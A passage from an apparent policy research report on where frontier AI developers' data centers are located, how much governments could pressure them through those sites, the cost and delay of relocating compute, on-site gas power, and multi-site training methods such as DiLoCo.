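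The study's main weakness is that more than a third of the investment (the bottom row) has no known operator, partly because planned projects may not have announced one. Where Richardson and colleagues identified an operator, American companies had about 75% of the investment, so their true share could be well above 48%. The search question may also have favored government-backed projects over ordinary commercial ones. The data end before the recent wave of very large AI projects abroad, such as the one in the Emirates.

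The researchers estimate how much of the world's computing the US government might have some legal claim over. They start with 54% for data centers on American soil, a Synergy Research Group figure that covers more than AI, and add 48% of the remaining 46%, for a total of 76%. If the American share of investment were the same among unidentified operators as among identified ones, the total would be about 89%.

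The study also has some evidence on how easily a developer could build abroad. About 12% of the projects had reported setbacks such as delays, cancellations or trouble finding customers, most often because of politics and regulation in the host country or a shortage of money, energy, staff or chips. The rate was 30% in Malaysia, 27% in Ireland and 25% in France and the Netherlands. These rates depend on what the press reported, and countries with unreliable power may attract few projects. Still, a developer that moves abroad to avoid one country's rules could easily be delayed by another's planning system.

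### One developer's sites

Anthropic is a good test of how concentrated one developer's computing is, because it rents from several owners and Epoch AI has identified some of its sites. Two of these sites are less certain than the rest, as Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* and *Amazon Ridgeland* both list Anthropic's use as speculative. Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* lists Anthropic as the likely user of Lake Mariner, a former coal plant on Lake Ontario.

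| Site | State | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | Anthropic's use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | SpaceX | 1,246 | Shared with SpaceX and Cursor |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | Only listed user |
| Colossus 1 | Tennessee | SpaceX | 340 | Whole site |
| Madison Mega Site | Mississippi | Amazon | 284 | Speculative |
| Ridgeland | Mississippi | Amazon | 228 | Speculative |
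| Lake Mariner | New York | AI XPV Platform | 42 | Likely |

The largest state's share of Anthropic's listed capacity is between 39% and 54%, depending on how much of Colossus 2 Anthropic uses, which nobody has published. Without that site, the others total 1,931 MW, and Indiana has 54% of it. If Anthropic used all of Colossus 2, the total would be 3,177 MW and Tennessee would have 50%. The largest share is lowest, at 39%, if Anthropic uses about 700 MW of Colossus 2, because the two states then have equal capacity.

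Indiana's true share is probably lower, because the table is incomplete. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reported that the Amazon sites serving Anthropic include one in Pennsylvania, which is not in the table. But if Anthropic does not use the two Mississippi sites, Indiana's share excluding Colossus 2 rises to 73%.

Even 39% would give Indiana or Tennessee a lot of leverage over what Anthropic does next year. But both states have a reason not to use it, since New Carlisle and Colossus 2 are among the largest data center investments in the world.

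OpenAI has spread its sites more widely. Epoch's June list shows it using or planning to use data centers in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, New Mexico, Wisconsin, Georgia, Arizona and the Emirates. OpenAI owns none of these sites, which belong to Oracle, Microsoft, SoftBank and G42. Most frontier developers rent, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, but Google and Meta own the sites they use. A closure order would tend to hurt Google or Meta more than a developer that rents, because they would also lose the value of the site.

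Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A government that wanted to act through the owners of this capacity would therefore have few companies to deal with.

### California

None of the five largest sites is in California, although the state has a law on frontier developers and several of them have their head offices there. The five sites that Epoch expects to be largest once built are also in other states: Wisconsin, Indiana, New Mexico, Louisiana and Tennessee. The list from June has more than 50 sites, and none has a name that suggests it is in California. The database has grown since then and may now include a few California sites, but no more than four, because the five states with the most sites are Texas, Ohio, Virginia, Nebraska and Iowa, and Nebraska and Iowa have four each.

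If California regulated AI through data centers in the state, it would therefore reach little or none of the computing that frontier developers are known to use. It could not shut down a data center in Indiana to stop a training run. Its leverage has to come from its customers, its researchers and the companies' offices, and developers could not escape that by moving their chips, because the chips are already elsewhere. For the same reason, the claim that a California law will drive AI development out of the state does not apply to the largest data centers.

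New York, which also regulates frontier developers, does appear in Anthropic's table, but with only 1% or 2% of the capacity. That share could change quickly, as Epoch expects Lake Mariner to grow from 42 to 378 MW by early 2027.

### Colossus 1 changes tenant

Musk's company xAI built Colossus 1 in 2024 inside a former Electrolux building, and SpaceX later acquired xAI. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic and SpaceX announced that Anthropic would use the whole site. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) reported more than 300 MW of capacity but did not give the deal's terms. xAI kept running on Colossus 2, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

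The terms came out two weeks later in SpaceX's S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, quotes the passage. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at both Colossus sites, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity ramped up. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) added up the payments. But either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is committed to only about three months of fees, or $3.75 billion, and SpaceX could withdraw the capacity on the same notice.

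Theory suggests that when computing is scarce, an owner can quickly re-let a site while the old tenant struggles to replace it. Colossus 1 supports the claim about owners. Anthropic was to get the capacity within the month, and Epoch assumes that its access had started by June 1.

The deal also suggests how hard the second half could be. Axios reported that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth in revenue and usage, but that both grew at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter, leaving it so short of computing capacity that it had to limit customers' use. It then rented computing capacity from a company that develops a competing model. A developer with such a shortage would have had great trouble replacing a site the size of New Carlisle.

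The change of tenant at Colossus 1 was not visible in satellite images. Epoch's June 15 image shows no major changes since February apart from some solar panels. Without the announcement and the filing, the analysts could have measured the site's power correctly but named the wrong user. Ownership records can also be unsettled. In June, Epoch listed Fluidstack as the owner at Lake Mariner, with Anthropic and G42 as users. By August, it listed AI XPV Platform as the owner and Anthropic as the likely user.

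### Which model, and whose orders

Even a correct list of users does not show which model a developer trains at a site. Epoch estimates what the hardware could do, and the same chips can train a model, run an older one for customers, or do several jobs at once. Albergotti reported in October 2025 that most of the chips in Amazon's cluster for Anthropic were doing inference. The best evidence on training tends to come from the companies. SpaceX, for example, stated in its S-1 that it was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2.

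The people using the chips may also be far away. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues point out in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that a supercomputer's location does not settle who uses it, since many are available through the cloud. A company in California or China might be using a cluster in Malaysia, and the satellite images would look the same either way. Epoch's June list includes a site in Johor, Malaysia, with 280,000 H100-equivalents, but gives no owner or user for it.

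Maps and ownership records also don't show which companies would obey which governments. If Tennessee ordered Colossus 1 to close, the order would presumably go to SpaceX, and Anthropic would lose the computing there even if the violation was SpaceX's. If California ordered Anthropic to stop a training run at Colossus 1, SpaceX would have no duty to enforce the order unless a law or contract gave it one, and $15 billion a year in fees would give it a reason not to. The federal government could give orders to both companies, but for data centers in Johor or Abu Dhabi it would also have to deal with the host government.

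## Cost models: how long a replacement site takes and what delay costs

A developer that loses a data center has to find or build another, and the cost depends mostly on how long that takes. The most detailed public estimates come from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank that built a financial model to explain why companies choose particular countries for data centers.

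### The Carnegie model

In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) compare the same hypothetical 100 MW data center in ten countries (the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Finland, the United Arab Emirates or UAE, India, South Korea and Australia). For each country, they estimate the owner's costs for construction, chips, electricity, staff and taxes, when the site would open, and what it would earn over twelve years. They discount future amounts by about 6% a year, because money that arrives later is worth less, and add the business's estimated value at the end. The total, which they call life-cycle value, is about $10 billion for a site in the United States.

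In the model, the site's revenue is the rent from its chips. The researchers assume that a new Nvidia GB200 chip rents for $10 an hour and is in use 70% of the time, that rents fall as newer chips come out, and that the owner replaces its chips every four years. At first the site earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. If the owner uses the chips instead of renting them out, the rent stands for what the computing is worth to the owner.

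The researchers then changed one input at a time for the American site.

| Change | Loss in life-cycle value ($ million) |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | 550 |
| Doubled electricity price | 441 |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | 338 |
| Three-month delay | 178 |
| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60% of it | 172 |
| End of the upfront tax deduction for equipment | 61 |

A one-year delay costs 5.5% of the site's value, more than any other change in the table. A company should therefore be willing to pay twice the normal price for electricity if this lets it open a year earlier.

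The model's $550 million loss is much smaller than a year's revenue at full capacity, about $2.4 billion, because a site that opens a year late still gets its revenue later and also pays for its chips later. Moving $10 billion back by one year at 6% costs $566 million, nearly the same as the model's estimate. That estimate applies to a site that hasn't been built yet. It is far too low for a developer that loses a running site full of chips it has already paid for.

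The model's weakest assumption is that revenue is the same in every country, because a 5% rise in revenue raises the site's value by about 8.5%. When the researchers checked this assumption against cloud prices for older chips, most countries were within a 10% band, but South Korea was 23% higher. The UAE's lead over the United States is only 3.5% of the site's value, so a modest difference in prices could reverse it. The estimated cost of delay is more reliable because it depends mostly on the discount rate. That rate suits a company like Google, but a start-up that pays more for capital would lose more by waiting.

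Rents also leave out the competitive advantage that a frontier developer gets from more computing. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a developer with more computing can train better models, win more customers and use the models to speed up its own research. A developer that falls a year behind might lose much more than a year's interest on a building.

### Time to power in different countries

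The researchers estimate a time to power of 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Most of the other countries take between two and three years. These are averages, and times vary widely within countries. The American figure fits Texas better than California, and a grid connection takes about three years in Scotland but can take five or more in the rest of Britain.

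For the United States, the researchers started with 20 sites in Epoch AI's database. Sites that relied mainly on on-site power took an average of 13 months to open their first phase, and those that relied on the grid took 25. The researchers raised these figures to 18 and 30 months because queues for the grid have grown and Epoch may have picked unusually fast projects, then averaged the two to get 24. They had much less data for other countries. Their estimate of 39 months for a grid-connected site in India rests mainly on two projects by one company, Colt.

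These estimates count from when the company announces the project or begins construction, so they leave out the search for land and the early planning. Including those steps can make a big difference. Colt took six years from buying the land to opening a 100 MW site in Mumbai. A developer that suddenly needed a replacement would also have to find land and plan the project, unless it already had a site in reserve.

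If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall from second place to fifth in life-cycle value, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. A developer therefore has real alternatives for one site, but the whole industry has fewer. France, for example, could find room for one developer's next gigawatt but not for every developer's. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that American AI data centers will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of US generating capacity, but 25% of Japan's, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's.

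### What causes the wait

Most operators want to connect to the grid, and getting a connection is usually the slowest step. Before a utility connects a large new user, it must study whether the grid can carry the load and stay stable, and the user may have to wait in a queue. In the United States, the process can involve several utilities, a regional grid operator, regulators, landowners and local governments. A data center there can now wait as long as seven years for a connection, according to Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid*. In the UAE, officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI first.

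The grid also needs more power plants, which have their own connection queue. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a new American power source took an average of five years to connect in 2023, up from less than two years in the early 2000s. Grid operators had designed the process for a few large plants, then received applications from many small wind and solar projects.

A new site also needs transformers, which change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances and then be used safely. Manufacturers make large ones to order, and the wait in North America averages more than two years and can reach five, compared with one year before the COVID-19 pandemic. Most big data centers are built far from cities, on sites that often need new transmission lines too. A typical line between Indian states takes 30 to 36 months to build, and disputes over land often add years.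 One South Korean line, due in 2019, is eight years behind schedule.

New gas-fired power plants need turbines, whether they serve the grid or a single data center. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that gas turbine orders rose 70% in 2025. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the agency's research, puts the wait at five years for turbines and two to three years for transformers.

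A developer can wait for all these things at once, so the longest wait matters more than the sum. Moving abroad helps with only some of these waits. A developer that leaves Germany for Finland avoids the German grid queue but still has to wait for turbines and transformers from the same few manufacturers.

### How far on-site gas shortens the wait

A developer can avoid the grid queue by generating electricity at the site, usually with gas turbines or large piston engines. In the Carnegie estimates, this brings an American project's first chips online after 18 months instead of 30. Many companies plan to keep the generators as backup once the grid connection arrives.

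On-site power costs more than grid power, but the difference is small compared with the value of opening a year earlier. Rabobank's *The sprint* puts on-site power at $100 to $165 per megawatt-hour, against $90 to $95 for alternatives on the grid. For a gigawatt used around the clock, that adds between about $40 million and $660 million a year. Opening ten 100 MW sites a year earlier would gain $5.5 billion, so even at the highest price the developer could run on gas for eight years before the extra cost exceeded the gain.

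On-site power gets harder to provide as data centers grow. When a power plant on the grid fails, hundreds of others can make up the supply, but an isolated data center needs its own spare generators. The IEA calculates that such a site must build 30% to 70% more capacity than it uses. Because turbines are so scarce, the agency doubts that on-site power is faster than a grid connection for large data centers.

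AI training also makes a site's power use fluctuate, which a large grid can absorb better than a few turbines can. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) report in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* that the load at Colossus 1 in Memphis jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which can wear out a turbine's shaft. xAI had to install 150 MW of batteries to smooth the load.

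Gas supply and air permits also cause delays. An American plant that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant in a year faces a full federal review, and Holbrook and colleagues calculate that even a plant with good emission controls reaches this threshold at about 259 MW. Disputes over turbine permits have delayed some projects. At Project Jupiter, an Oracle site in New Mexico, the gas pipeline was due in August 2026, but on August 14 the pipeline company postponed it to February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027 and enough for the full 2.45 GW in mid-2028.

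Analysts at SemiAnalysis, which sells data on this industry, are still much more optimistic than the IEA. They count 75 gigawatts of firm equipment orders for on-site power at AI data centers. Developers have partly got around the turbine shortage by buying piston engines, which utilities seldom want. In September 2026, OpenAI was about to start up a 1.4-gigawatt site in Shackelford County, Texas, that runs on more than 500 such engines and has no grid connection.

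Most of this on-site capacity has yet to be built, though. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) counts 47 gigawatts of on-site gas projects for American data centers, but according to the IEA only about a fifth of these projects have started clearing land or building. SemiAnalysis itself expects just 3 gigawatts of data center capacity to be running on on-site power by the end of 2026. Gas has clearly shortened the wait for sites of a few hundred megawatts, and Shackelford County will be one of the first tests of whether it can do the same for a gigawatt site.

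### How long Abilene took

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is the usual example of fast construction, but sources give very different figures for how long it took. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that the first phase had power after 13 months. Converge Digest's *Crusoe energizes Abilene data center online with Oracle and NVIDIA GB200 racks* reports that the first two buildings came online in "just over a year". Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives a dated history that explains most of the differences.

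| Milestone | Date | Months since land clearing began | IT power running (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chips arrive | June 2025 | 13 | Not known |
| Building 1 fully running | September 2025 | 16 | 103 |
| Building 2 fully running | December 2025 | 19 | 206 |
| Buildings 3 and 4 running | May 2026 | 24 | 412 |
| Buildings 5 and 6 running | September 2026 | 27 | 618 |
| Buildings 7 and 8 running | November 2026 | 29 | 824 |

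The time to the first chips is 13 months, to one full building 16 months, and to the whole site an estimated 29 months. In April 2026, Epoch AI pushed the estimated completion date from July to November, according to its *Changelog*. Epoch AI also notes that some companies count a site as "operational" when it first draws power, and others when its computing clusters go online.

The eight buildings at Abilene started running an average of about 24 months after land clearing began, so a developer waiting for a similar replacement site would lose the equivalent of about two years of its full capacity. In an earlier group of 13 large American sites, Epoch AI found that the time from the start of construction to a gigawatt of total power, including cooling, ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, although some of these dates were still forecasts.

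Abilene is a weaker example of what on-site gas can do. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* reports that the site's 360 MW gas plant took 13 months to build, but this is a different period from the 13 months to the first chips. Work on the plant began in December 2024 and ended in January 2026, four months after Building 1 was fully running. Some turbines were in place by the time Building 1 was fully running, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that the first phase relied partly on gas. However, company officials call the plant a backup and say that most of the electricity comes from the grid, according to *OpenAI, Oracle show off first Stargate data center in Texas*.

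Abilene's existing substation better explains the fast start. It dated from 2022 and was expanded in 2024, and Epoch considers its 200 MW enough for the first two buildings. The much larger substation for the other six still looked unfinished in January 2026. A developer that has to leave a site quickly may not find another with 200 MW ready to use.

### War in the Gulf

The fastest country in the Carnegie estimates is within range of Iranian drones. On March 1, 2026, drone strikes damaged three Amazon Web Services data centers in the Middle East. According to Brookings, Amazon confirmed structural damage and power loss, and the fire suppression systems caused water damage. Iranian state media claimed that Iran's forces had attacked a site in Bahrain because the site supported American military and intelligence operations.

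The UAE's estimated time to power of 22 months does not account for the war, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues also tested two war scenarios. In the milder one, construction takes six months longer, building costs other than chips rise by 10%, and war insurance costs 0.5% of the investment each year. The UAE then goes from 3.5% ahead of the United States to 1.7% behind. In the more severe one, construction takes a year longer, the same building costs rise by 20%, and insurance costs 1% a year. The UAE then falls to sixth place, 7.8% behind the United States.

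Both scenarios may understate the cost of insurance. The researchers cite an estimate that war cover in the Gulf rose to 5% of the insured value, five times the rate in their severe scenario. An owner could lower the cost by insuring only part of a site, but would then bear the rest of the risk itself. Iran has publicly threatened OpenAI's Stargate site in the UAE.

The war therefore gives the American government somewhat more leverage over developers, because it makes the place they could move to fastest less attractive. If the fighting stops for good, this extra leverage will probably fade as insurers and builders return to normal terms.

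### One gigawatt, three ways to leave

Suppose a developer runs a data center with 1 gigawatt of IT power in the United States, and the government introduces a rule the developer dislikes. The estimates below multiply the Carnegie results for 100 MW by ten and keep the same time to power. This linear scaling is an assumption and probably optimistic, because a gigawatt is harder to connect than 100 MW.

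At this scale, rent comes to nearly $2 billion a month while the chips are new, which seems about right for the current market. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, which would be the same price per megawatt if the fee covered 625 MW. That is more than Colossus 1 has and much less than the two Colossus sites have together.

But the developer loses less than the full rent, because closing a site also cuts the owner's costs. The owner stops paying for electricity, which takes up to 5% of revenue, or $0.1 billion a month. It can also move or sell its chips. By Epoch's estimates, the servers and networking equipment cost about $25 billion, so if they last four years, they lose about $0.5 billion of value each month that they run. Subtracting electricity and this loss of value from the rent leaves $1.4 billion a month. Staff, repairs and taxes would reduce that further, and rents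 fall as the chips age, so a rough guess for the lost profit is $1 billion a month.

The most expensive choice is to abandon the running site before building a replacement. In the UAE, the first chips would start running after 22 months, and the site would reach full capacity over the following 12. The developer would lose the equivalent of 28 months at full capacity, or $28 billion. If it owned the old site, it would also lose some of the roughly $13 billion it had spent on the building, land and grid connection. It would also need American permission to send advanced chips to the Gulf.

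A developer that is short of computing power could lose much more. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt can bring in $100 billion a year from customers who pay to use a model, with gross margins above 90%. That revenue is about four times the Carnegie rent. But gross margin leaves out the cost of research and of training the next model, and the estimate assumes that all the chips serve paying customers. The $100 billion is better read as the most a developer could lose than as its profit.

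The developer could also keep the old site running, obey the rule, and leave when the replacement is ready, losing almost no computing. It would mainly lose whatever part of the $13 billion it cannot recover, plus the cost of following the rule for two or three years. If it needed a second site anyway, it might keep both until the old chips wear out, and lose even less. A tenant has no building to sell. Anthropic, for example, can end its agreement with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, so it could leave almost for free once it had a replacement.

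The cheapest choice is to keep the old site and build only the next one elsewhere. The developer's only loss is then any extra time it takes to get power at the new location. Carnegie's estimate of $5.5 billion for a one-year delay applies directly here because it is net of costs.

| Where the developer goes | Time to power (months) | Abandon the running site | Place only the next site there |
|---|---|---|---|
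| UAE (without war) | 22 | $28 billion | Gain of $0.9 billion |
| Another US site | 24 | $30 billion | No difference |
| United Kingdom | 34 | $40 billion | $4.6 billion |
| South Korea | 40 | $46 billion | $7.3 billion |
| Germany | 42 | $48 billion | $8.3 billion |

The last two columns count only time. With electricity, taxes and other costs included, the UAE's gain would be about $3.5 billion, and the two war scenarios would turn it into a loss of $1.7 billion or $7.8 billion. The third column also leaves out the value of the old building.

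OpenAI did something like this at Abilene. It had planned to expand the site to 2.1 GW but decided to put that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took the adjacent 900 MW site, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Because Microsoft's site is also in Texas, the state lost little from OpenAI's decision.

A government can credibly threaten a developer with a loss of tens of billions of dollars only if it can close a running site before the developer has a replacement.

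### What a safety law would cost the developer

These sums are far larger than the official estimates of what regulating AI would cost, though none of those estimates is an exact comparison. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that a state commission to oversee frontier AI companies, proposed in a ballot measure, would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly paid from fees, assessments and penalties. That estimate covers the regulator's costs but not what the companies would spend on their own staff, tests and reports.

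The other official figure covers the private sector but is for a bill about chips, H.R. 3447, which would require companies that make, sell or transfer advanced AI chips to give the government information on request. CBO (2026), the office that estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expected the requirement to cost these companies less than $214 million a year combined.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) gives an unofficial estimate for developers of large models. It puts the cost of complying with even the strictest version of the Act then under discussion at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model, or $0.7 million to $13.4 million for a $1 billion model. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules, which is a reason for some caution, and its analysis covered only models trained with 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP.

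Suppose a safety law cost one developer $200 million a year, which is probably high for a law about reports and tests. The total would be about $470 million over the 28 months it would take to replace a gigawatt in the UAE, less than 2% of the $28 billion the developer would lose by abandoning its site. It is also about a tenth of what the developer would lose by placing its next site in Britain instead of the United States. Even if the law cost five times as much, avoiding that cost alone would not justify either move.

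The comparison changes if the law delays the developer. If a regulator made it hold back a finished model for three months, and this left a gigawatt of computing idle, the developer would lose about $3 billion. The loss might be smaller, because it could probably use the chips for something else, but a competitor not subject to the rule might meanwhile take its customers. By contrast, a three-month delay in opening a new gigawatt site costs about $1.8 billion. A developer that expected to wait for approval every year would have good reason to build in a country where opening a site takes slightly longer, provided that the rule did not apply to it there.

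Market access, by contrast, discourages companies from leaving a country. In the Carnegie model, a 5% loss of revenue reduces a site's value by roughly 8.5%, or $8.5 billion for a one-gigawatt site, slightly more than the penalty for building in Germany. If leaving a country also meant losing even a small share of its customers, the lost sales could easily outweigh any saving on compliance.

The California Legislative Analyst's Office wrote that companies could change their research, development or investment decisions in response to the measure, but that it was uncertain whether they would. It did not try to predict whether companies would leave.

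### Why an existing site loses its hold

Most of a data center's capital cost is for equipment that can be moved by truck and that owners replace every three to six years. Epoch puts servers and networking at about two-thirds of the capital cost, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a Bank of America estimate of about 80% for IT equipment.

Brookings notes that chips such as Nvidia's H100 are portable enough for smugglers to carry. But a single rack of the newest servers can weigh more than a pickup truck, according to the IEA, and it needs a building with suitable cooling and power. Moving a whole cluster would therefore take planning, though a freight company could handle it as an ordinary job.

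The replacement cycle matters even more than the trucks. Every four years or so, the owner has to decide where to install $25 billion worth of new chips for each gigawatt, and it can send them anywhere it has power and permission. The old site has an advantage because it already has a grid connection. A Wall Street analyst told the Carnegie researchers that "power rules everything right now". As long as that is true, the developer will usually want to refill the old building, and the grid connection does more than the chips to keep it there. If grids catch up with demand, the connection will become less of a reason to stay.

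An existing site also becomes less important as others grow. Since August 2024, the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center has doubled about every seven months, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it grows almost elevenfold in two years, so a site that was once the largest and did not expand would have roughly a tenth of the leader's capacity two years later.

Colossus 1, for example, held the record in September 2024 with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 had 1,475,000 by the end of November 2026, 27 months later. Without any expansion, Colossus 1 would have had 7% of Colossus 2's capacity by then, as the trend predicts. It had 19% because its owner had nearly tripled its capacity.

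The trend may be slowing. In Epoch's June 2026 list, the capacity of the largest site rises from 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028, when Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana is due to reach that size. This is a doubling about every ten months. At that pace, a site that starts as the largest and doesn't grow would still have a fifth of the largest site's capacity after two years. Companies may announce larger sites before January 2028, or finish the listed sites late.

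An old site is still useful when its share of the record shrinks, because its chips can serve customers or run experiments. The developer would lose income if a government closed it. But a government that wants influence over the largest training runs can't rely on a site that was the biggest two years ago. It needs the developer to keep expanding the site, as Amazon is doing for Anthropic at New Carlisle. In June, Epoch expected New Carlisle to grow to 1.7 million H100-equivalents by March 2028.

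## Engineering experiments: training across several sites

The cost estimates for leaving assume that a developer that loses a gigawatt site needs another one. The developer would lose much less if it could split a training run among smaller sites that already have power, or if the run didn't need a gigawatt.

### Why chips normally sit together

During training, each chip processes part of a batch of data and calculates how the model's weights should change. The chips then combine their results so that they all start the next batch with the same weights. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that chips normally exchange these updates several times a second. The difficulty in training across several sites is the amount of data the chips must exchange. Distance itself adds little delay, because a signal crosses 1,000 km of optical fiber in about 5 milliseconds.

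Suppose two sites train one model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At two bytes per parameter, each site has 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits, of changes to send after every batch. Sending them takes 16 seconds over a link that carries 1 terabit per second in each direction. Computing each batch might take 5 seconds, the figure Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* uses for a very large run. The chips would be idle about three-quarters of the time, and a run with 100 days of computing would take 420 days.

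The sites can avoid most of this delay by working through many batches before they exchange anything.

| Batches between exchanges | Computing time (seconds) | Exchange time (seconds) | Share of time spent computing | Length of a 100-day run (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 16 | 24% | 420 |
| 30 | 150 | 16 | 90% | 111 |
| 100 | 500 | 16 | 97% | 103 |
| 500 | 2,500 | 16 | 99% | 101 |

A rich company can also buy a faster link. By Epoch's figures, one pair of modern fibers carries about 51 terabits per second, which would cut each exchange from 16 seconds to 0.3, even if the sites exchanged changes after every batch.

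### DiLoCo and its successors

The table doesn't show how exchanging updates less often affects the model. Each site trains its own copy on different data, so the copies drift apart, and the developer needs a way to merge them without making the model worse.

The usual method comes from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, start every site with the same weights and let each one train alone for a fixed number of batches. Each site then subtracts its new weights from the old ones. The average of these differences over M sites is

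Δ = (1/M) × Σ (old weights − new weights at each site)

A second optimizer moves the shared model in the direction of Δ, plus some of the movement from earlier rounds. This works much better than simply averaging the weights. With eight sites, the method performed as well as ordinary training and needed 500 times less communication.

Later results were less favorable. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), going from one site to eight has the same effect on the model as cutting its training computation by a factor of 1.5. Epoch roughly extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as one site for the same result. The factor of 1.5 is probably a better guide to large runs than the first experiment, which used a single dataset, because it comes from a study of how DiLoCo behaves as models grow. A company with eight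 campuses could tolerate that penalty, but a network of thousands of small contributors would be at a serious disadvantage.

DiLoCo reduces the total traffic, but each exchange still sends the whole model at once. A 2025 version called Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues. It also rounds each number to 4 bits. Epoch estimates the combined reduction in bandwidth at a factor of 100.

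In both versions, every site still waits for the slowest one. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) removes this wait. Each group of chips trains at its own pace and sends fragments of its weights to a central program, which merges them as soon as a minimum number of groups have sent theirs. The program gives more weight to groups that have processed more data. If a group fails, the others continue, and the failed group loads the merged weights when it returns.

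Google does this mainly for reliability. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 2.4 million chips has a failure every 13 seconds. The researchers simulated such a cluster and measured the share of time it spent on useful training.

| Independent groups | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 69% | 40% |
| 2 | 94% | 80% | 54% |
| 8 | 98% | 94% | 80% |
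| 16 | 99% | 96% | 86% |

These failures were simulated, and the physical experiments used only thousands of chips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a test in which researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The method needed 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary synchronized training, and the model did as well on standard benchmarks as one trained in a single data center.

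Developers therefore have a reason to adopt such methods even if no government threatens to close a site. But a run that can continue when a group of chips fails can also continue when a government closes a site. If the run is spread evenly over eight sites, closing one removes about an eighth of the developer's computing power for the run. In the inequality for whether a developer complies, V, the monthly value of the lost computing, falls to an eighth of what it would be at a single site.

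### Companies linking their own campuses

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that train across their own data centers from communities that pool chips over the internet. The companies have far more chips and can build dedicated links between their sites.

Epoch worked out what a 10-gigawatt training run would require if it were spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, each next to a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. A 4,800 km ring of fiber would connect the sites. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, and training it would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times as much as xAI's Grok 4, the largest run at the time.

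Each batch would take about 4.8 seconds to process. Epoch wanted the sites to exchange their changes to the model within 250 milliseconds, which would add at most five days to a 100-day run. Signals take 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km, and sending the changes at 6,000 terabits per second takes roughly another 200 milliseconds, so the total is just within the limit. This design doesn't use DiLoCo, because the sites exchange changes after every batch.

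The network would cost about $410 million, mostly for laying the fiber. This would add less than 1% to the $90 billion cost of building the data centers. The servers would cost another $150 billion.

Epoch still expects companies to prefer a single campus where they can get one. Long links can fail, and a developer with 23 sites has to work with many permitting systems and find skilled workers in each place. A future training method might also need more communication than long links can carry. Epoch expects training runs to use single sites up to about a gigawatt, and networks of sites once a run needs more than 10 gigawatts. Companies would build these networks mainly to get enough power, since many utilities can supply a few hundred megawatts but hardly any can supply 10 gigawatts in one place.

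Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. Google's buildings were close together and Nvidia's run was a test, so neither proves that a developer would trust its most expensive model to long-distance links. Microsoft is building a network to link its AI data centers in different regions for large training runs.

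A network like Epoch's would weaken state governments' control over the developer much more than the federal government's. No single site would have more than about 8% of the network's electrical power, but all 23 sites would be under federal law. To escape federal law, the developer would have to put sites abroad, and bandwidth would not necessarily prevent this. The MAREA cable under the Atlantic carries 200 terabits per second, a thirtieth of what Epoch's 72-trillion-parameter model needs. But 1% of the cable's capacity could send the changes for a trillion-parameter model in 8 seconds. If the sites exchanged changes every 100 batches, this would add less than 2% to the length of the run. The developer would still need permission to install advanced chips at the foreign site.

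### Pooling chips over the internet

Volunteers and small companies have to use ordinary internet connections. A typical home connection can upload about 60 megabits per second. Epoch calculates that at this speed, a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take 5,000 years to train if the computers exchanged full updates after every batch.

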